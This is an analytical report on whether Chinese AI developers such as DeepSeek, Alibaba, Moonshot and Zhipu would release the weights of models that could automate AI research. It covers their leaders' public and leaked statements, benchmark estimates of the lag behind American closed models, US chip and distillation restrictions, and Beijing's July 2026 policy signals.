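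Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of chips explains why Chinese companies publish weights. They note that Alibaba, with the most computing power in the country, also publishes the most models, while start-ups with much less have often tried to charge for access. That pattern holds for the number of models, but for flagships it is closer to the reverse. ByteDance keeps its flagship closed and Alibaba usually does, while Moonshot and Zhipu publish theirs. Interconnected reports that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Outside hosts were therefore reaching customers that Moonshot would otherwise have turned away.

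ByteDance's position also has a drawback, since foreign companies that refuse to send data to a Chinese API cannot run Doubao on their own servers. That matters less to a company with so much business at home. If Moonshot used the money from its listing to buy enough chips and kept doubling its revenue, it would have less need for outside hosts and the publicity of a release. It would still have to win over foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers, and could offer them a private licence instead of open weights.

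## What Chinese AI leaders have said about releasing AGI

Chinese AI leaders often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities, and some talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass them. A model that could do an AI researcher's job would be close to AGI, so their remarks on releasing AGI are some of the best evidence of whether they would release such a model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has come closest to promising to publish AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has praised open source in a speech about superintelligence. The other leaders mostly discuss open source and AGI separately, and a few have described circumstances in which they would rather keep a model closed.

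### Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, the month DeepSeek got its name, Liang told Waves, a brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, that the company was going to build AGI and could "share most of our training results publicly" (于, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). He wanted even the makers of small apps to have cheap access to large models, and he did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He did not say that DeepSeek would never close its models, and "most" allowed it to withhold some results.

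When Waves interviewed Liang again in July 2024, the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, explaining that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. The word "first" could imply that openness suits an early stage of the company's growth, but he gave no date or condition for ending it.

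His answer did not mention AGI, although he had said earlier that AGI was DeepSeek's destination. He also said in the interview that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, but less than two years later it was doing so. Unlike that statement, his promise about open source was not limited to the short term.

### What he told investors in May 2026

In May 2026 Liang spoke online for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside financing. A Chinese text of the talk, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, spread online in July. In it, Liang says "our strongest model will possibly be open-sourced too", because he sees no clear benefit in closing it. His word, *keneng*, can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on Yicai's report of the transcript, translates it as "likely". On either reading, the remark is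 weaker than "we will not" in 2024.

The text is unofficial, as is the GitHub copy that Cheung and Wang cite. According to the text's heading, neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg could not verify it and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions. The text also reads like an uncorrected transcription, with sentences that break off, and Liang's video drops out just as he begins to explain when open source would hurt profits.

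The substance of his remarks is better supported. On 22 May, two months before the text spread, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. Bloomberg had also reported that he pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that DeepSeek then suspended its second financing, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. A fabricated transcript might also have frustrated him, but pausing a deal with investors makes more sense if one of them had leaked a real one. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Liang promised investors continued openness, though the exact phrase about the strongest model rests on the unconfirmed text.

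### Would Liang's reasons still hold for AGI?

In the transcript, Liang defends openness with an argument about the size of the AI market, which he supposes might eventually account for 10% or 20% of the economy. He argues that a company that tried to take 5% of GDP for itself would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share became too small for a company to survive on. He concludes that restraint is the best strategy and that publishing models is a form of restraint. The argument is specific to AGI, because he thinks ordinary software markets were too small for it to apply.

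Liang also makes open source conditional on modest profits. DeepSeek prices its API so that a server pays for itself in about ten months, which he equates to earning back roughly six times its cost. (This fits a five-year working life, which is common for servers.) At that price, he says, outside hosts cannot undercut DeepSeek, so publishing the weights costs it nothing. But he concedes that open source would hurt a company seeking a hundredfold profit, because a host could offer the same model at twenty times cost. A model that could automate AI research might well be worth a hundred times what it costs to run, so whether DeepSeek published it would depend on Liang's willingness to forgo that profit.

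Both arguments are about selling a model, and neither covers a model that DeepSeek uses to build its successor. Liang expects such a model. On his roadmap, AI first has to learn continually, as a new employee does, and can then develop its own next version. He says this will happen gradually. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English translation of selected questions and answers, he says the first goal of DeepSeek's models is "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful", and that they should help the company build the next version faster.

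Elsewhere in the talk, Liang predicts that AI companies will eventually differ mainly in cost, timing and user experience. If DeepSeek published a model that sped up research, it would lose some of its timing advantage over rivals. Liang also promises that DeepSeek, unlike Alibaba, will not publish a worse model than the one it runs for customers. That promise does not cover a model that DeepSeek has not yet offered to customers, so the company could use an automated researcher privately for months without breaking it.

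ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from the leaked minutes that Liang "seems to implicitly assume" that AGI will be open, and notes that AGI's dangers never came up in the four-hour meeting. This is weaker evidence than a decision to release AGI would be, because Liang may never have considered what he would do if openness conflicted with the company's interests. DeepSeek also expected to stay behind for some time. Liang said it could not yet afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, so "our strongest model" would probably not be the world's strongest.

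### Eddie Wu and superintelligence

Wu gave his main speech on the subject at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He said that AGI would free people from 80% of their routine work and that ASI would create "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that the last stage of his roadmap was a system that improves itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) described the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence.

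In the same speech, Wu said that in the era of superintelligence, open-source models would create far more value and reach far more places than closed ones. He added, "We firmly choose open source" (translated in GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming*, 2025), and gave support for developers as the reason. He was predicting which models would be more useful and stating a company strategy, but he did not say that Alibaba would publish the weights of a superintelligent model.

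Alibaba launched the full version of Qwen3-Max at the same conference and did not publish its weights. Wu may not have seen a contradiction, because he wanted Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era". Google publishes the core of Android but keeps its app store and many services proprietary, and Alibaba similarly publishes some Qwen models and withholds others.

Wu's use of the term AGI also makes his statements hard to apply. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025 that AGI was no longer just a concept but a present reality. If so, Alibaba was already publishing AGI, and a promise to release it would mean little. Liang uses a stricter definition, under which AGI still needs a breakthrough in continual learning. The meaning of a promise to release AGI therefore depends on how the speaker defines the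 term, and a promise about a company's strongest model is easier to check.

### Leaders who have given reasons to close

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave the clearest reason for withholding a leading model when he said in 2024 that opening one would be irrational, but he has not said what he would do if Moonshot took the lead. Alex He expects Chinese companies in general to reason the same way and to have stronger incentives to protect their weights if they catch up with American companies or overtake them.

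Most Chinese AI leaders still say they are behind. At a Beijing meeting about AGI in January 2026, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie said the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. Yang and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also appeared at the meeting. *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, ChinaTalk's abridged translation of the event, includes among its listed themes whether China's lead in open source had brought it closer to the United States. Tang's "two legs" remark also leaves both options open.

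A company might also withhold a model's weights for safety reasons. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below certain thresholds. This would rule out publishing the weights of such a model, but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has publicly supported open source since then, but he does not appear to have said whether Zhipu would publish AGI.

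Yao has spoken more directly about dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report that he said at a Hong Kong event in November 2026 that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He did not say that Tencent would withhold a model that crossed the threshold. Earlier that month, Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model and then released it. Tencent would find this harder with research ability, because AI research draws on the programming and mathematics abilities that customers pay for.

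### Praise of open source in general

Robin Li of Baidu reversed his position on open-source models. In April 2024 he told his staff that closed models would keep their lead. That July, in an interview during the Shanghai AI conference, he called open-source models an "IQ tax", a Chinese expression for something only fools pay for. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open-source its next Ernie model. Li told investors he had learned from DeepSeek that releasing the best models helps people adopt them.

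Li's reversal took seven months and followed a competitor's success. He could presumably change his mind again if publishing stopped winning users. He has been sceptical about AGI, saying in 2024 that it was more than ten years away. None of his well-known remarks about open source concern AGI.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax told the Chinese outlet LatePost in January 2025 that if he could start again, he would open-source his models from the first day. At the Shanghai conference that July, he said that AGI would serve the general public and should not belong to any single organisation, but he did not say that MiniMax would publish the weights of such a system. Mars Xue, a MiniMax vice president, told a Shanghai forum that the company's goal was to share intelligence "with everyone" (Xue (2026)), which it could do through an app without releasing weights.

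Other executives have tied open source to cloud sales. Zhou Jingren of Alibaba credited it with bringing developers and companies into a shared ecosystem and promoted Alibaba's paid platform in the same state television discussion, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. At Davos in January 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, praised open ecosystems because customers want a choice of models. He was also sceptical of AGI as "one big super system", according to a Tencent Cloud press release (2026). These remarks are about current products and are weak evidence of what either company would do with a far more powerful model.

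| Speaker | Date and audience | Statement | What it commits him to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024, business press | DeepSeek "will not change to closed source" | A general promise, without exceptions or mention of AGI |
| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026, investors (unconfirmed text) | The strongest model will "possibly" be open | The nearest thing to a promise about AGI, if profits stay modest |
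| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025, developers and customers | Open models will create more value in the era of superintelligence | A strategy, with no promise to publish any particular model |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | July 2025, Shanghai AI conference | AGI should not belong to a single organisation | A view on ownership, with no promise of weights |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | March 2024, Chinese press | Opening a leading model would be irrational | A condition for closing |
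| Tang Jie, Zhipu | May 2025, *People's Daily* | Open and closed source are "two legs" | Nothing; he keeps the option to close |
| Robin Li, Baidu | February 2025, investors | Opening the best models helps adoption | Praise of open source in general |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | November 2026, Hong Kong event | Models will reach a threshold of real harm | A warning, with no rule on release |

### OpenAI's and Meta's promises

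American developers made comparable promises earlier, so there has been more time to see whether they kept them. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 because of fears of misuse, though it published the weights that November. It offered GPT-3 only through an API from 2020, and it did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

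OpenAI's leaders privately planned to become less open than they had promised in public. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI published the email only in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. If the May 2026 transcript is accurate, Liang told investors in private much the same as he has said in public, though they might have preferred to hear that he would protect his best model. That is a good reason to think he meant it then, but he could still change his mind.

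No Chinese leader has stated a plan to release AGI as plainly as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did in January 2024, when he said that Meta planned to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". That April he added that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, he promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which succeeded its open Llama models in April 2026, although it released the smaller Muse Glimmer openly in August.

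Meta's case is a worrying precedent for anyone relying on Liang to keep releasing open models. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, as Liang does at DeepSeek, so no shareholder could force him to abandon open releases. He also had a stronger commercial reason to stay open, because DeepSeek depends on selling access to its models and Meta, he argued in 2024, did not. Meta still closed its flagship model after Llama 4 disappointed developers, while it was spending heavily to catch up. Yang's rule that leaders close their models and laggards open them fits OpenAI but doesn't explain Meta, since a company that is behind may also close a model to recover a large investment.

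The American cases are an imperfect guide. Chinese companies have more reason to publish, because they are short of chips and foreign customers distrust their servers. Baidu also moved in the opposite direction, from closed to open. But in all three cases, the company changed its policy when its leaders changed their view of its interests, whatever they had said before.

### What could hold a leader to his word

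None of these statements gives anyone a legal right to a model's weights, and most of the investors who heard Liang's remarks in May have no voting rights. A licence such as MIT protects people who already have a model but does not oblige the developer to publish the next one. The Chinese government could also forbid a release that a founder had promised.

Staff may have more influence. Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek's vision requires open source, that he could not organise people without that vision, and that keeping the team together is the company's only core interest. If he stopped releasing the flagship model openly, researchers who had joined to do open work might leave. The risk of losing them would matter less once a model could do much of their work, which is also when he would have most to gain by breaking his promise.

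DeepSeek has already qualified the promise Liang made to Waves in 2024. Its December 2026 rules allow its committee to withhold the weights of a model that is too dangerous. The exception is reasonable, but Liang did not mention it to Waves.

DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai could produce a firmer statement, because the company would have to describe its business and risks in a prospectus and could be liable if the description were misleading. If DeepSeek said there that it intended to publish its most capable models, that would be more reliable than a leaked transcript, though it could still change the policy later by telling its shareholders.

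## How far Chinese open-weight models are from automating AI research

A promise like Liang's to publish DeepSeek's strongest model would be hardest to keep if that model could do the work of DeepSeek's researchers. No company in China or the United States has announced such a model. Independent testers put the best Chinese open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed American ones, which still need people to plan and check much of their research. Chinese companies have kept the gap this small partly by renting American chips abroad and, American companies allege, by training on the outputs of American models. Both became harder in the autumn of 2026, so the gap may grow.

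### Measurements of the lag

The most general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It had found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had not been catching up on this index.

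The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its test results, recalculates every score, and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. When the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The 5% rule can count them as equal because their uncertainty ranges overlap so much. Epoch AI also found that closed models led by eight points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

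The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro's ability was about equal to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old.

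CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. In cyberattack ability, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier only for cyberattack ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, single-skill tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

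Later estimates are at the upper end of these ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyberattack tests in October and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs in September.

| Tester and date | Model tested | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
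| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

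### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers could have seen the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. CAISI also has a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

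Epoch AI thinks open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared the two kinds of benchmark and concluded that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts serve degraded versions of a model. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own rented servers and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

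The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) describes three methods. Comparing an open model with the closed model that scores just below it makes the lag look long, because that closed model came out earlier. Comparing it with the closed model just above makes the lag look short, because that one came out later. The third method fits smooth trend lines to both groups and measures the distance between them, but this can hide a sudden jump by one model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the date when a closed model first reached the same score, and finds that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, although the best closed model at the time scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

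A model can also match its rivals at one kind of work and lag far behind at another. When Moonshot's K3 beat the American models at building web pages in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead over. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The lag that matters for automated AI research is the lag on research work, which none of these estimates measures directly.

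### Tests of research work

Chinese models score better on the few tests that come closer to research. GLM-5.2 led all the models tested on PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents train a small model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also came close to or beat the best American models on research tests, but Moonshot and Alibaba ran and reported those tests themselves. PortBench shows how far a result can fall when someone else designs the test in private.

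The lag between open and closed models has varied widely on WeirdML, an older benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not fully match it.

AI researchers' choice of tools is informal evidence of how useful a model is, but it is hard to inflate by training on a benchmark. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on their own organisations' computers. They liked that it was fast and simple to use for work on frontier AI systems. These researchers could presumably have paid for a closed model, so GLM-5.2 was useful for at least some of their work.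 But they were still choosing the problems and checking the results.

Chinese companies say their models help build their successors, but their accounts do not show how far the automation has gone. DeepSeek has said only that its engineers use V4 for coding, and MiniMax's claim that M2.7 did much of its own reinforcement-learning research rests on internal tests. Coding, fine-tuning small models and reproducing papers have clear goals, so they are easier to test than choosing which experiment should get a month of computing time. OpenAI reported that its own agents did very little planning of that kind.

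### What a lag of months means for the length of tasks

The length of the tasks a model can complete gives a rough way to turn months of lag into a difference in usefulness. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its test tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it may skip some releases, so it does not offer a complete comparison with Chinese models.

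If the time horizon doubles every four months, about the rate Anthropic gave in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and open models follow the same curve later, the best closed model's horizon is 2^(L/4) times as long as the best open model's, where L is the lag in months. That is twice as long for a lag of four months and about 3.4 times as long for seven. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, the best open one could complete tasks of about five to eight hours. With CAISI's lag of eight months, it could complete tasks of four hours.

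The result is sensitive to the doubling time. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of about eight months for cyberattack tasks. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would make the tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter. The same lag in months therefore means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

The example applies a lag from cyberattack tests to research, although AISI warns against doing that. It leaves out the effort of checking work that fails half the time and the computing power needed for experiments. It may also exaggerate the difference in usefulness, because people can divide a 16-hour job into shorter pieces for a weaker model. If American laboratories' models speed up the laboratories' own research, their lead could grow instead of staying the same.

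The lag can still give a rough date. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern. If Chinese open-weight models stayed four to eight months behind, one would reach that level between January and May 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which would put a comparable Chinese open-weight model between July and November 2028. These dates assume that OpenAI meets its target, that Chinese companies can keep up, and that they release the weights. The dates could well be later, because they count from when OpenAI has a system internally, while the measured lag counts from public release.

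### China's shortage of computing power

Cheung and Wang report that Liang, in an unconfirmed talk to investors, said China was two years behind because it had only 5% of America's computing power. He also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Chinese factories could not make enough Huawei chips. Liang had an interest in persuading investors that DeepSeek needed their money, but the 5% figure is plausible given the roughly tenfold difference in AI spending between the two countries in 2025.

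Training runs show the same shortage. The largest Chinese runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1×10^25, so the largest Chinese runs have matched the compute of a model more than three years old. Its estimates for GPT-5 (6.6×10^25) and xAI's Grok 4 (5×10^26) are larger but speculative.

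Chinese models are nevertheless much better than GPT-4, because developers have learned to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, with little more than 1% of Grok 4's estimated training computation. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had six more months than xAI to learn from others' methods, and perhaps from their models' outputs. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies can also spend a larger share of their computing power on training, because AI use took off later in China and they have fewer customers to serve.

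Those savings would help less with automated research, which would also need chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. The Interconnects article gives a first-hand account of shocking Moonshot's staff by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand advanced chips to work with. If a Chinese company and an American one had equally good AI researchers, the American company could run more of them and test more of their ideas. A Chinese company would therefore gain less from keeping such a model to itself than an American company would, but publishing the model would also help rivals who have more chips to run it on.

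### The American rule on overseas data centres

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could get around American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to provide American chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

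A Chinese company that stayed under that threshold could still fine-tune models or run small experiments, but it could not train a new flagship in a reasonable time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that maximum. At that rate, 750 H100s would do about 3×10^17 operations a second and would need more than two years to reach 2×10^25 operations, the size of the largest Chinese runs.

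The rule gives some operators that already rent to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, and the Commerce Department will review each request separately, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The rule's effects also reach beyond existing contracts. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia told partners to stop delivering servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

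On 26 November, Reuters reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot, citing people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, which carries the same report, adds that Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

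A longer interval between flagship releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a Moonshot flagship is four months behind the frontier when it appears and the company releases nothing better until its next flagship. With six months between flagships, the lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. With twelve months, it grows to sixteen and averages ten. Releases from other Chinese companies in between would shorten the lag of Chinese open models as a group.

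Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems built around its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but he thinks the switch to Chinese chips could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

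### Distillation claims and denials

American companies say that Chinese developers have also depended on distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

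Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture, VOA reports. The other accused companies denied the claims or did not comment, according to GSMinfo. Some of the evidence against these denials comes from Reuters, which examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from ChatGPT and other American systems. One Reuters source said in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. This source's account contradicts a general denial of distillation, but Moonshot's narrower claim about why K3 improved could still be true.

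The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at web design. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company copying their answers would collect few good examples. Moonshot could also have trained K3 more on web design, which customers pay for.

If each of the 200 million exchanges in the alleged copying contained a thousand tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion, so the exchanges could supply only a small part of the text for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. But they would be a large and valuable collection for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to do particular tasks well. Chan similarly expects American safeguards against distillation to slow updates to existing models soon, and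 the chip rule to do more damage to the pretraining of new flagships. However, Reuters' sources said that such safeguards had already delayed GLM-5.5, a new flagship.

The dispute matters for automated AI research because OpenAI and Anthropic might stop selling their best research models and use them only internally. If the American account is right, Chinese companies would lose the examples that have helped them keep up, and the lag could become much longer than eight months. If Moonshot's account is right, the withdrawal would slow Moonshot much less, and chip supply would matter more. Reports of delays to GLM-5.5 support the American account for Zhipu, but they rely on unnamed sources, and American companies benefit when Washington believes Chinese progress is copied.

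A withdrawal would also distort measurements of the lag. Epoch AI can compare open models only with closed models that have enough public test results, and it notes that leading laboratories already hold back some of their strongest models. If they held back more, the measured lag could shrink while the real one grew. A Chinese open-weight model might then lead every public ranking and still be far behind the models OpenAI and Anthropic used for their own research. But its developer would have the best model that customers could buy, and Yang said in 2024 that publishing the weights would be irrational for a company in that position.

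## The July 2026 Shanghai conference and the ministry's talks with AI companies

A Chinese company that wanted to publish the best model on the market would also need the government to allow it. Two events in July 2026 gave some idea of what the government was considering. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had been meeting leading AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on all countries to encourage open source. Officials from the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, attended the private meetings with companies, and on the day of Xi's speech the NDRC published a plan for sharing open-source AI with other countries.

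### Both halves of Xi's speech

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, the official English text, Xi (2026) made four recommendations to the world's governments. The first, on economic growth, was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that every industry could benefit from AI. The second, on risk, was to pass laws, monitor the technology, prepare for emergencies and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he also urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

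Xi did not mention weights or any particular company, and he did not say how capable a model could become before its developer should keep it private. Webster notes that Xi's phrase for open source goes back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Officials now use it for open weights as well, but it still has the older, broader meaning of sharing technology across industries.

Webster disagrees with some commentators who took the speech's line on open source as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risk. He compares the speech with Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and notes that the 2023 generative AI measures also give development and security equal emphasis. He thinks the government supports open models but has not yet decided how much risk it will accept from them.

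The warning about loss of control was newer than the praise of open source. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. In January he had raised the danger for future technologies in general. Arcesati is not sure he meant "loss of control" as AI safety researchers use the term. Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, and an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech leaned towards a broad idea of preserving human judgment and power. If Xi was thinking of AI systems that escape human direction, his warning applies directly to automated AI research.

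Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, concluded from the speech that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, because Chinese models give it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She still expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another consultancy, thinks officials could treat the dangers of the models themselves as remote when Chinese models lagged behind, but are taking those dangers more seriously as the models approach the frontier.

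Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American chip controls. Reuters reported that officials in Beijing had just discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under China's own national security law.

### An action plan and two standards

The NDRC and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development at the conference. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists its eight parts as data, computing power, open-source sharing, the use of AI in industry, training, standards, safety governance, and ethics. On open source, the departments encourage countries to jointly build international communities and create an ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed", according to China Daily's *China to step up global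 cooperation on AI* (2026).

The words "secure" and "well-governed" leave room for conditions on release, but the official summaries of the plan do not include any. The government's global action plan of July 2025 more explicitly called for "open source compliance systems", as translated in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Even that wording does not clearly refer to dangerous abilities, because compliance in open source usually means following licences and copyright law.

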